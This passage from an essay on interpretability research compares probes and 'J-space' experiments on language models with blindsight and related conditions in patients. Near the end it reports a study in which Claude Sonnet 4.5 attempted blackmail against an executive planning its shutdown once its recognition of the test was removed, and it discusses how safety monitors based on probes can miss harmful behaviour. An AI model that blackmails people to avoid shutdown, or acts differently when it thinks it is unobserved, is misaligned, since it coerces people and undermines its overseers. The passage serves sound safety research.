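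The probe could use several sets of weights, or "slots", to read the same trait in different forms. It identified 29.7% of the traits with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% by chance. One slot read the current character's trait almost perfectly, and another read the previous character's. The two slots' weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11). While processing a sentence about Bob, the model therefore held information about Alice, the previous character, in a different form from its information about Bob.

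To find out what the model did with this "prior-entity" information, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Each of their four tests had 200 trials.

In the first test, the researchers asked the model who came after Alice. They also ran the model on a second version of the list, in which Alice and Carol had swapped places so that David came after Alice. They then copied the internal activity for the sentences about Bob and David from the second version into the first. This made the model more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob", although the activity for Alice's sentence had not changed. The model apparently found the answer by searching for a sentence marked as following Alice's.

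In the second test, the question was whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. At the word "cool", the researchers added a direction representing "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely to. The intervention worked when they changed the input to the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, but not when they changed what later tokens could retrieve. The model therefore seems to compare the two characters while processing Bob's sentence. Perhaps only the result of the comparison reaches the answer, not Alice's trait itself.

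The other two tests used direct questions about Alice's trait, either whether anyone in the list was tall or what the tall character was called. Copying activity into Alice's sentence changed the answers, but copying it into Bob's had almost no effect, even though a probe can read the previous character's trait there.

The model can still report Alice's trait by getting it from Alice's own sentence, so it has little need for the copy in Bob's. Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences in which one word has to carry two facts, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Over 400 prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who did what. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, usually succeeded with the harder sentences too, so the limit may not apply to more capable models.

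Bogdan and Lindsey compare their results to blindsight but warn that the comparison may treat the model too much like a person. One difference is that the model answers all four kinds of question in words. The prior-entity information influences what it reports about order and conflict, but the model apparently cannot use that information to answer a question about Alice alone.

### Avoiding a word and bridging a gap

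Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing the J-space in the ways researchers test consciousness in people. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts.

One test resembles the exclusion task, in which GY had to name the place where a pattern had not appeared. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers deleted the direction for "France" from either the early or the late part of the range of layers where the J-space has meaningful content.

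Deleting it from the late layers made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions, as expected if those layers help to choose the next word. Deleting it from the early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model failed to avoid naming France about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model needs the early content to withhold an obvious answer but not to give it.

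This supports the idea that working against a habitual response requires a workspace. It also makes report a less reliable sign of a workspace, because the model could still name France after losing the early J-space content it needed to avoid the name. White made a similar point about people, arguing that information needs only a route to speech to be reportable. A correct answer from a model therefore does not show that it can still use the information for every task.

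The other test is a version of trace conditioning, in which people learn to connect two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the J-space study, proposed giving the model sequences in which the first word determines the last. Whenever "violin" comes first, for example, "river" comes last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was longer, but not when the two words were adjacent.

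A person has to keep the first event in mind during a gap, whereas a language model can use attention to retrieve its earlier internal states. The first word is therefore still available after the gap, and the difficulty may be in finding it among the other words. Longer sequences may also be harder in general. A useful control would be a task that is equally hard but has no gap.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

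Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at the non-profit Eleos AI Research, distinguish three claims one could make about these results. The weakest is that a model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a *privileged stream*, in which shared mechanisms hold them together and earlier contents influence later ones. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to many specialised modules.

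Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream but are not convinced one exists. Different representations might become reportable through separate mechanisms and have little to do with each other. The lens would still group them, because it selects anything that tends to lead to a word.

This affects whether a model could show partial broadcast. If there is only a privileged set, there may be no shared channel, and some information may just have more uses than other information. Partial broadcast also requires a reasonably clear list of consumers. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that processing outside the J-space happens in separate modules, and Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a model may consist of many overlapping circuits of very different sizes. It would then be hard to say which consumers a full broadcast should reach.

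The evidence for ignition is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the layer where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The overall activity also switched sharply, though the J-space began to do so somewhat sooner. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of all-or-none entry, but they note that the model lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

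They had also thought that 25 active directions was a lot for a workspace, since people can usually hold only three or four things in working memory. Later tests with word lists suggested a smaller capacity. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at any point in the list, and only one or two in any single layer. It could hold many related words at once, probably because they all represented one category.

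Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with two colleagues on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping J-space content weakly affected what the model reported, in the expected direction. Telling the model to hold something in mind moderately affected the J-space. Tests in which the model worked in several languages gave similar results, but tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic did not. For two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so those results did not show that the model was reasoning through the intermediate step.

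Nanda thinks the failures may have come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but has no strong view on whether it is a global workspace. He does not list the language swap or the line-length test among his experiments, so his replication supports the general method more than the two findings that most resemble the patients' results.

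### Which patients the results resemble

The four tests that helped to distinguish between the explanations for patients also apply to models, with some changes. An undamaged model easily passes the first, which is whether the pathway does the same job in a healthy brain. The last, whether information outlasts the stimulus, means less for a model that can look back at earlier text. The other two tests are more useful.

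| Result in the model | Can the information serve a new task? | Does a question make it reportable? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing continues in Spanish after the swap | Yes, from the J-space | It is already reportable | Healthy people grasping under a size illusion |
| Line breaks without numbers in the J-space | Yes, once a question requires it | Yes | Neglect and extinction |
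| Previous character's trait affects order and conflict | Not for direct questions about the trait | Not from this copy | "Same or different" judgements in extinction |
| "France" named but not avoided | No, it fails when the model must avoid the name | The model can still name it | GY's exclusion task |
| Adjacent words linked, but not across a gap | Not tested | Not tested | Amnesia in trace conditioning |

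In the language experiment, the swap gave the model false information for its reports but left its writing correct. The Ebbinghaus illusion may likewise distort healthy people's reports of size more than their grip. The model's case is clearer because the researchers know exactly what they changed. The model is less like DF, who had no accurate information about width available for report.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result to blindsight because the count affects behaviour but isn't in a form that the model reports. But asking about the count brings the number into the J-space, and the model can then also use it for arbitrary tasks such as finding its first letter. Cues restore reports more readily in neglect and extinction than in blindsight, so the line-length result is more like those conditions. It may be even more like the state of healthy people who have not yet noticed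 a sound.

The prior-entity results resemble those of the patients with extinction who could tell whether two objects were the same but could not name the one on the left. Farah objected that a vague impression might be enough for the comparison. That objection is weaker here, because a probe can read the particular trait. But Bogdan and Lindsey measured how well the probe did this in long descriptions, and tested how the model used the information in short lists. Also, the patients could not name the object on some trials, whereas the model could still find Alice's trait in her own sentence.

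The model could name France but not avoid it, which is the closest match to GY's failure on the exclusion task. The researchers caused the model's failure by deleting a known piece of J-space content. This makes it more plausible that GY failed because the information was missing from his workspace, but it cannot rule out Phillips's explanation that GY followed a poor strategy.

None of these results is a clear case of partial broadcast. The line count and the prior-entity information look more like separate routes, although Bogdan and Lindsey did not use the Jacobian lens to check whether the prior-entity information was outside the J-space. An experiment on the model's *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another, comes closer to one. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that carried J-space content most strongly and faithfully.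 They then inserted a concept into the J-space while the model read a prompt, and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought.

The model reported the concept on 9% of trials, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce its reports. The concept had therefore entered the J-space but seldom reached the answer, much as cutting fibres in the brain might keep information from speech. Showing that the broadcast was partial would also require evidence that the concept still reached other processes in the model, for example by influencing a choice the model made without naming the concept.

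## Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Bogdan and Lindsey found that the copy of Alice's trait in Bob's sentence affected their model's answers about order and conflict. If they had asked only direct questions about Alice, they might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use that copy.

*Idle information* is information that a probe can read but that none of the model's tested computations use. Because this definition depends on which computations have been tested, a new test could show that the model uses information previously classed as idle.

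### What a probe measures

To train a linear probe, researchers give a model many inputs for which they already know the right label, such as "true" or "false", and record the model's internal state for each. The state is a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new inputs.

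If the probe accurately separates true from false statements, the model's states must differ between them. But the probe's weights are not part of the model, and the model's later layers need not compute the same weighted sum. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as the absence of the word "not".

A powerful probe might also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which researchers give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe that succeeds at this must be memorising, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing whatever a linear probe could read about it and checking whether the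 model's predictions got worse. How well a probe could read a property was a poor indicator of how much removing it worsened the predictions.

A probe can read much that has nothing to do with the task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could read almost everything about the scene from the models' internal states, including the number and colours of objects that the question was not about. Probes could read some of these details even from the scores the model gave to its most likely next words. The model did not use these details for that question, but it might have needed them for the next one.

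### Images that change while the answer stays the same

A vision-language model usually has an encoder that processes the image and a language model that writes the answer. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six such models by blurring the part of each image that the question was about. The blur left the model's next-word probabilities nearly unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

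Zhang then took 83 cases in which the blur had hardly affected one of the models and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The blur changed the models' most likely answer in only 2–11% of the same cases.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that information can enter the model without affecting its answers. Zhang selected the cases because one model's output barely changed, so that model's answers were bound to be stable. The other five models are better evidence, although models tend to be insensitive to the same pictures. The probes also detected blur, which the questions were not about, and a model can reasonably ignore blur if it can still recognise the object in question, such as a dog.

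Zhang measures the gap by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. But random guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.5, so more than half of this gap would remain even if the encoders had encoded none of the information.

A better test changes something that should change the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. It usually gave the familiar number for both pictures in a pair.

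The researchers trained a probe at every layer to read the count. In about half of the cases when the model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer assigned the true number a probability above 50%. These probes were small neural networks, which are more powerful than linear probes, so they may have worked out the count from visual details that the model had not yet combined, much as an observer could work out a face from the diffuse code in the primary visual cortex.

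To test whether the count affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on a normal picture and, one layer at a time, replaced its state at the last token of the question with the state from the edited picture. This had almost no effect in the early layers. The average shift towards the true number, measured in log odds, rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. The state at the last layer determines the answer, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit. An extra leg therefore multiplied the odds of the true number over the familiar one by only about 1.35.

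Nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens. This suggests another explanation for the weak effect of earlier changes. The researchers replaced the state only at the last token, so the normal picture's tokens still carried the normal count, and attention at layer 27 may have brought that count back in. If so, the earlier copy of the count at the last token had little influence, but the model may still have used the count elsewhere.

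Models also seem to hold information about whether a video shows enough to answer a question. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made pairs of physics videos, one showing the outcome and the other hiding it behind a wall or stopping too soon. Models usually answered when they should have said they could not tell. Yet given one video of each kind, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B could pick out the unanswerable one up to 91% of the time. Adding a suitable direction to the model's state at a single layer made it decline to answer more often, and subtracting it made it decline less often.

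Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient also increased correct refusals. In one version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they rose from 22% to 89% on the videos with a hidden outcome. This resembles extinction, in which a cue can restore the missing report. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model whose internal states the researchers had probed. Across all the tests, the instruction raised its correct refusals from 28% to 39%, but it also raised its refusals of answerable questions from 1% to 9%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model refusing more often in general.

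### A small part that does most of the work

Information can matter to a model's answer even though most of what a probe reads has little influence on that answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with 90 two-step questions that each depended on a concept the question did not name, such as a country.

Gurnee and colleagues made a probe for each concept by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied it, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space (the states that dispose the model to say particular words) and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variation. They then swapped each part for the matching part of another concept's probe and counted how often the model's answer fit the new concept.

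| Part swapped | Answers that fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Holding the J-space fixed prevented the swapped remainder from changing it in later layers. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so the effect must have come mainly through those changes.

Changing the whole probe direction would have shown that the model used the concept, but not that the effect depended mostly on a small part of that direction. The rest of the direction can still contribute to the J-space and may have other uses. These questions all required an answer in words, but the model that kept writing in Spanish after a J-space swap must have relied on something other than the J-space.

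### A right answer behind a constant "yes"

A model may also use the information but turn it into the wrong answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change of meaning that made it wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time.

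The model scores "yes" and "no", and it answers "yes" when the *margin*, the "yes" score minus the "no" score, is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so it always answered "yes". The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But when one valid and one invalid conclusion were chosen at random, the valid one had the larger margin 88.7% of the time. A linear probe on the model's internal states ranked such pairs correctly 96.4% of the time.

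Signal detection theory explains this pattern well. The margin serves as the evidence, and zero is the criterion, which is far too low. The model's sensitivity along the margin, d′, was 1.72. By the formula for choosing between two intervals, an observer with this sensitivity should be right Φ(1.72/√2), or about 89%, of the time, close to the observed 88.7%. With a criterion halfway between the two bell curves, the same observer should get Φ(1.72/2), or about 81%, of yes/no questions right. When Villuri and colleagues moved the model's criterion to a value they had fitted on other kinds of argument, its accuracy rose to 81.0%.

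A single signal with a misplaced criterion therefore explains the model's constant "yes". GY had the opposite bias, a reluctance to say "yes", but his results with moving stimuli also fit a single signal. Putting four worked examples in the prompt corrected the model's bias about as well as the new threshold did. The average margin moved very close to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions barely changed.

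The probe still did better than the margin, so some information about validity may not have reached the answer, as with GY's guesses about static patterns. The probe's advantage in ranking pairs was 7.6 percentage points in this model but only about one point in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The study did not change the model's internal states, so the extra information could be unused or serve some other purpose.

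A model may also answer "yes" every time because it lacks the information to answer correctly. The same small model answered "yes" to every question about where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin ranked 54% of pairs correctly and the probe 58%, so a new threshold could recover hardly any information.

### Unseen images and blindsight

Researchers can do something similar to probing with people. Freethink's *Neuroscience research triggers revision of a leading theory of consciousness* describes an experiment that Ning Mei, Roberto Santana and David Soto published in 2022. They scanned seven volunteers' brains while showing them pictures of living and non-living things. Some pictures lasted only 25 milliseconds, and the volunteers could not recognise them. The researchers could still tell from brain activity whether such a picture showed something living. They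 found this information in areas involved in higher-order processing as well as in visual areas, and argued that workspace theories need revising.

The team also ran simulations with artificial neural networks on a similar task. A classifier could read the category from a network's internal layer even when the network's own answers were at chance.

In both cases, the decoding shows that information was present but not that anything used it. Workspace theory does not rule out information about unseen stimuli in frontal or parietal areas, because Dehaene and Naccache do not identify the workspace with a fixed set of areas. The theory would have a greater problem if such information in these areas guided several unrelated responses without ignition.

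Information that a model does not use is a poor match for blindsight, although researchers often compare unreported information in models to it. Researchers discovered blindsight because patients moved their eyes and hands towards things they said they could not see. Similarly, DF's grip changed with the width of a block, and LF's skin responded to the names of faces he could not identify. In each case, at least one system in the patient used the information, and researchers detected it through that system's response, whereas a probe can find information in a model without any such response.

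To find out which patient a model's state resembles, researchers have to change the state and measure the effect on several tasks.

| What the change affects | Likely explanation | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing anyone has tested | Idle information | An unseen picture decoded from a scan, if the person also guesses at chance |
| One kind of output, and never report | Separate route | DF's grasping |
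| Report, but only after a question or cue | Available information not yet in use | Extinction |
| The scores behind the answer, but not the answer itself | Response bias | GY's reports, if he had faint vision and a strict criterion |
| Several unrelated outputs, but not report | Partial broadcast | No clear case |

A single task cannot separate these possibilities. If researchers had tested only DF's descriptions of objects, they would have had no reason to think she could use information about width. Zhang's results have the same limitation, because the study recorded what the encoders registered but did not change the encoders' states to look for effects on other tasks.

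### From presence to use

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) propose four interventions for finding out how a system uses information in a workspace. They developed the interventions on small language models they built from separate modules. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. The modules can exchange information only through a shared workspace, so the model needs the workspace to answer "Where is the football?"

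First, the researchers switched off the workspace. Accuracy on questions that needed both modules fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that needed only one hardly changed. The model clearly depended on the workspace, but this test didn't show whether the first module sent the second the name of the person holding the ball or the finished answer.

The second intervention separates these possibilities. Suppose the original story puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, while another story puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. The researchers replaced the first module's message in the original story with its message from the other story. The output would be "room" if the model ignored the message, "kitchen" if it passed on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it received Bill's name and looked him up in its own memory. The models gave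 this last kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

Third, the researchers changed which record the second module searched for. When they left Bill's message in place but restored the original search for Jeff's record, the original answer returned in all but one case. When they kept the original message but installed the search for Bill's record, they got the swapped answer, again in all but one case. The message therefore worked by changing whose record the second module retrieved.

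The last intervention tests for broadcast. In a separate version of the model, one message went to three modules, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. After a swap, all three gave the right combined answer in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap.

These tests also show that a model can have a workspace without using it. In another version, a single module could read all the facts. The researchers switched off the modules' input from the workspace, and 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Replacing the workspace's content with content from another story changed none of the answers.

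But a small loss after removal does not prove that the model wasn't using the information. When He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was switched off. Yet swapping a message in the workspace still changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that combined both stories. The models had been using the workspace, but the other route could largely make up for its loss. Likewise, some of the tasks that Claude could still do after Gurnee and colleagues deleted J-space content may normally use that content.

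The secret swap of blocks in IG's delayed grasping task worked in a similar way, because a grip based on her memory would differ from one based on the block in front of her. Large language models are harder to test like this because researchers need to know what carries the information, which process receives it and what answer each explanation predicts. He and Wu managed this for one simple lookup task in an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters, where their swap raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They suggest the J-space as the next target.

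### What an empty lens reading means

Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens selects states by their effect on the model's words, so it shows nothing whether information is absent or present but unused. A probe can sometimes detect the information, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether it is unused or influences behaviour in a way the lens misses.

The lens can also miss information that the model does use, because it averages effects over many texts. If a state makes a word more likely in one text and less likely in another by the same amount, the average effect is zero, although the state matters in both. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no meaningful content in the first third of Claude's layers, and they do not know whether it is absent or the lens misses it.

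Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a clear case of a lens missing information that was present in the model. They studied Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times in a row. The usual lens, which measures effects on the final state, showed only punctuation in the first three rounds. They then made a separate lens for the end of each round. With these, when the model had to name the currency of a country shaped like a boot, "Italy" appeared in the second round, although the question did not contain the word.

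Images cause another difficulty. When Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to vision-language models in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, it ranked much the same uninformative words highest for different pictures. They had to subtract the average state for ordinary photographs to bring out the object in a particular picture. Their lens can read both the image encoder and the language model, and swapping the concepts it found could redirect the model's answers. It might help to show where the third leg in the edited ostrich picture stops having an effect.

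Finding a word with the lens does not prove that the model uses it either, since the model could continue the Spanish passage without relying on "Spanish" in the J-space. The lens detects the average effect of a state, which may differ from its effect in a particular task.

### Knowledge, monitoring and consciousness

Saying that a model "knows" something can mean that a probe can read it, that the model's scores reflect it, or that the model can use it. The small model that always said "yes" met the first two conditions but did not answer accordingly. A probe's success can also be misleading. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, so it had largely been reading whether a conclusion sounded plausible. The evidence that it read logic was stronger when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, because the probe then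 scored 92% with the premises and 59% without them.

A probe used to monitor a model may raise an alarm over information that plays no part in what the model is doing. For example, a model that reads an email about fraud has to represent fraud, whether or not it is committing any. Intervening on the model's internal states can help show which information affects its behaviour. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers deleted the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Its recognition of the test had therefore been preventing some bad behaviour, so that recognition is useful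 to monitor.

The opposite error is to be reassured when a reading shows nothing harmful. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not pass through the J-space, just as the line count did not seem to when the model broke lines. A plan might also involve a concept that no single token names. Intervening on every response would be slow, but researchers could intervene in advance to choose which signals to monitor and to look for harmful behaviour that those signals miss.

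A probe's success is weak evidence of consciousness at best. Workspace theory requires that many systems be able to use the information, and He and Wu object that assessments that look only for a workspace do not test whether it is used. Dennett's account also rules out information that the model does not use, because it has none of the effects that he thinks make information conscious. Chalmers requires only that information be directly available to control behaviour, so information that seems unused could still qualify if the model could use it at once when asked a new question.

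Under theories that allow experience without access, whether a model uses the information would not be decisive, but the probe provides no evidence of experience either. In Zhang's study, a probe detected the blur with 82% accuracy using the internal states of an image encoder that belonged to none of the six models. A successful probe may show little more than that the information was in the input and survived processing.
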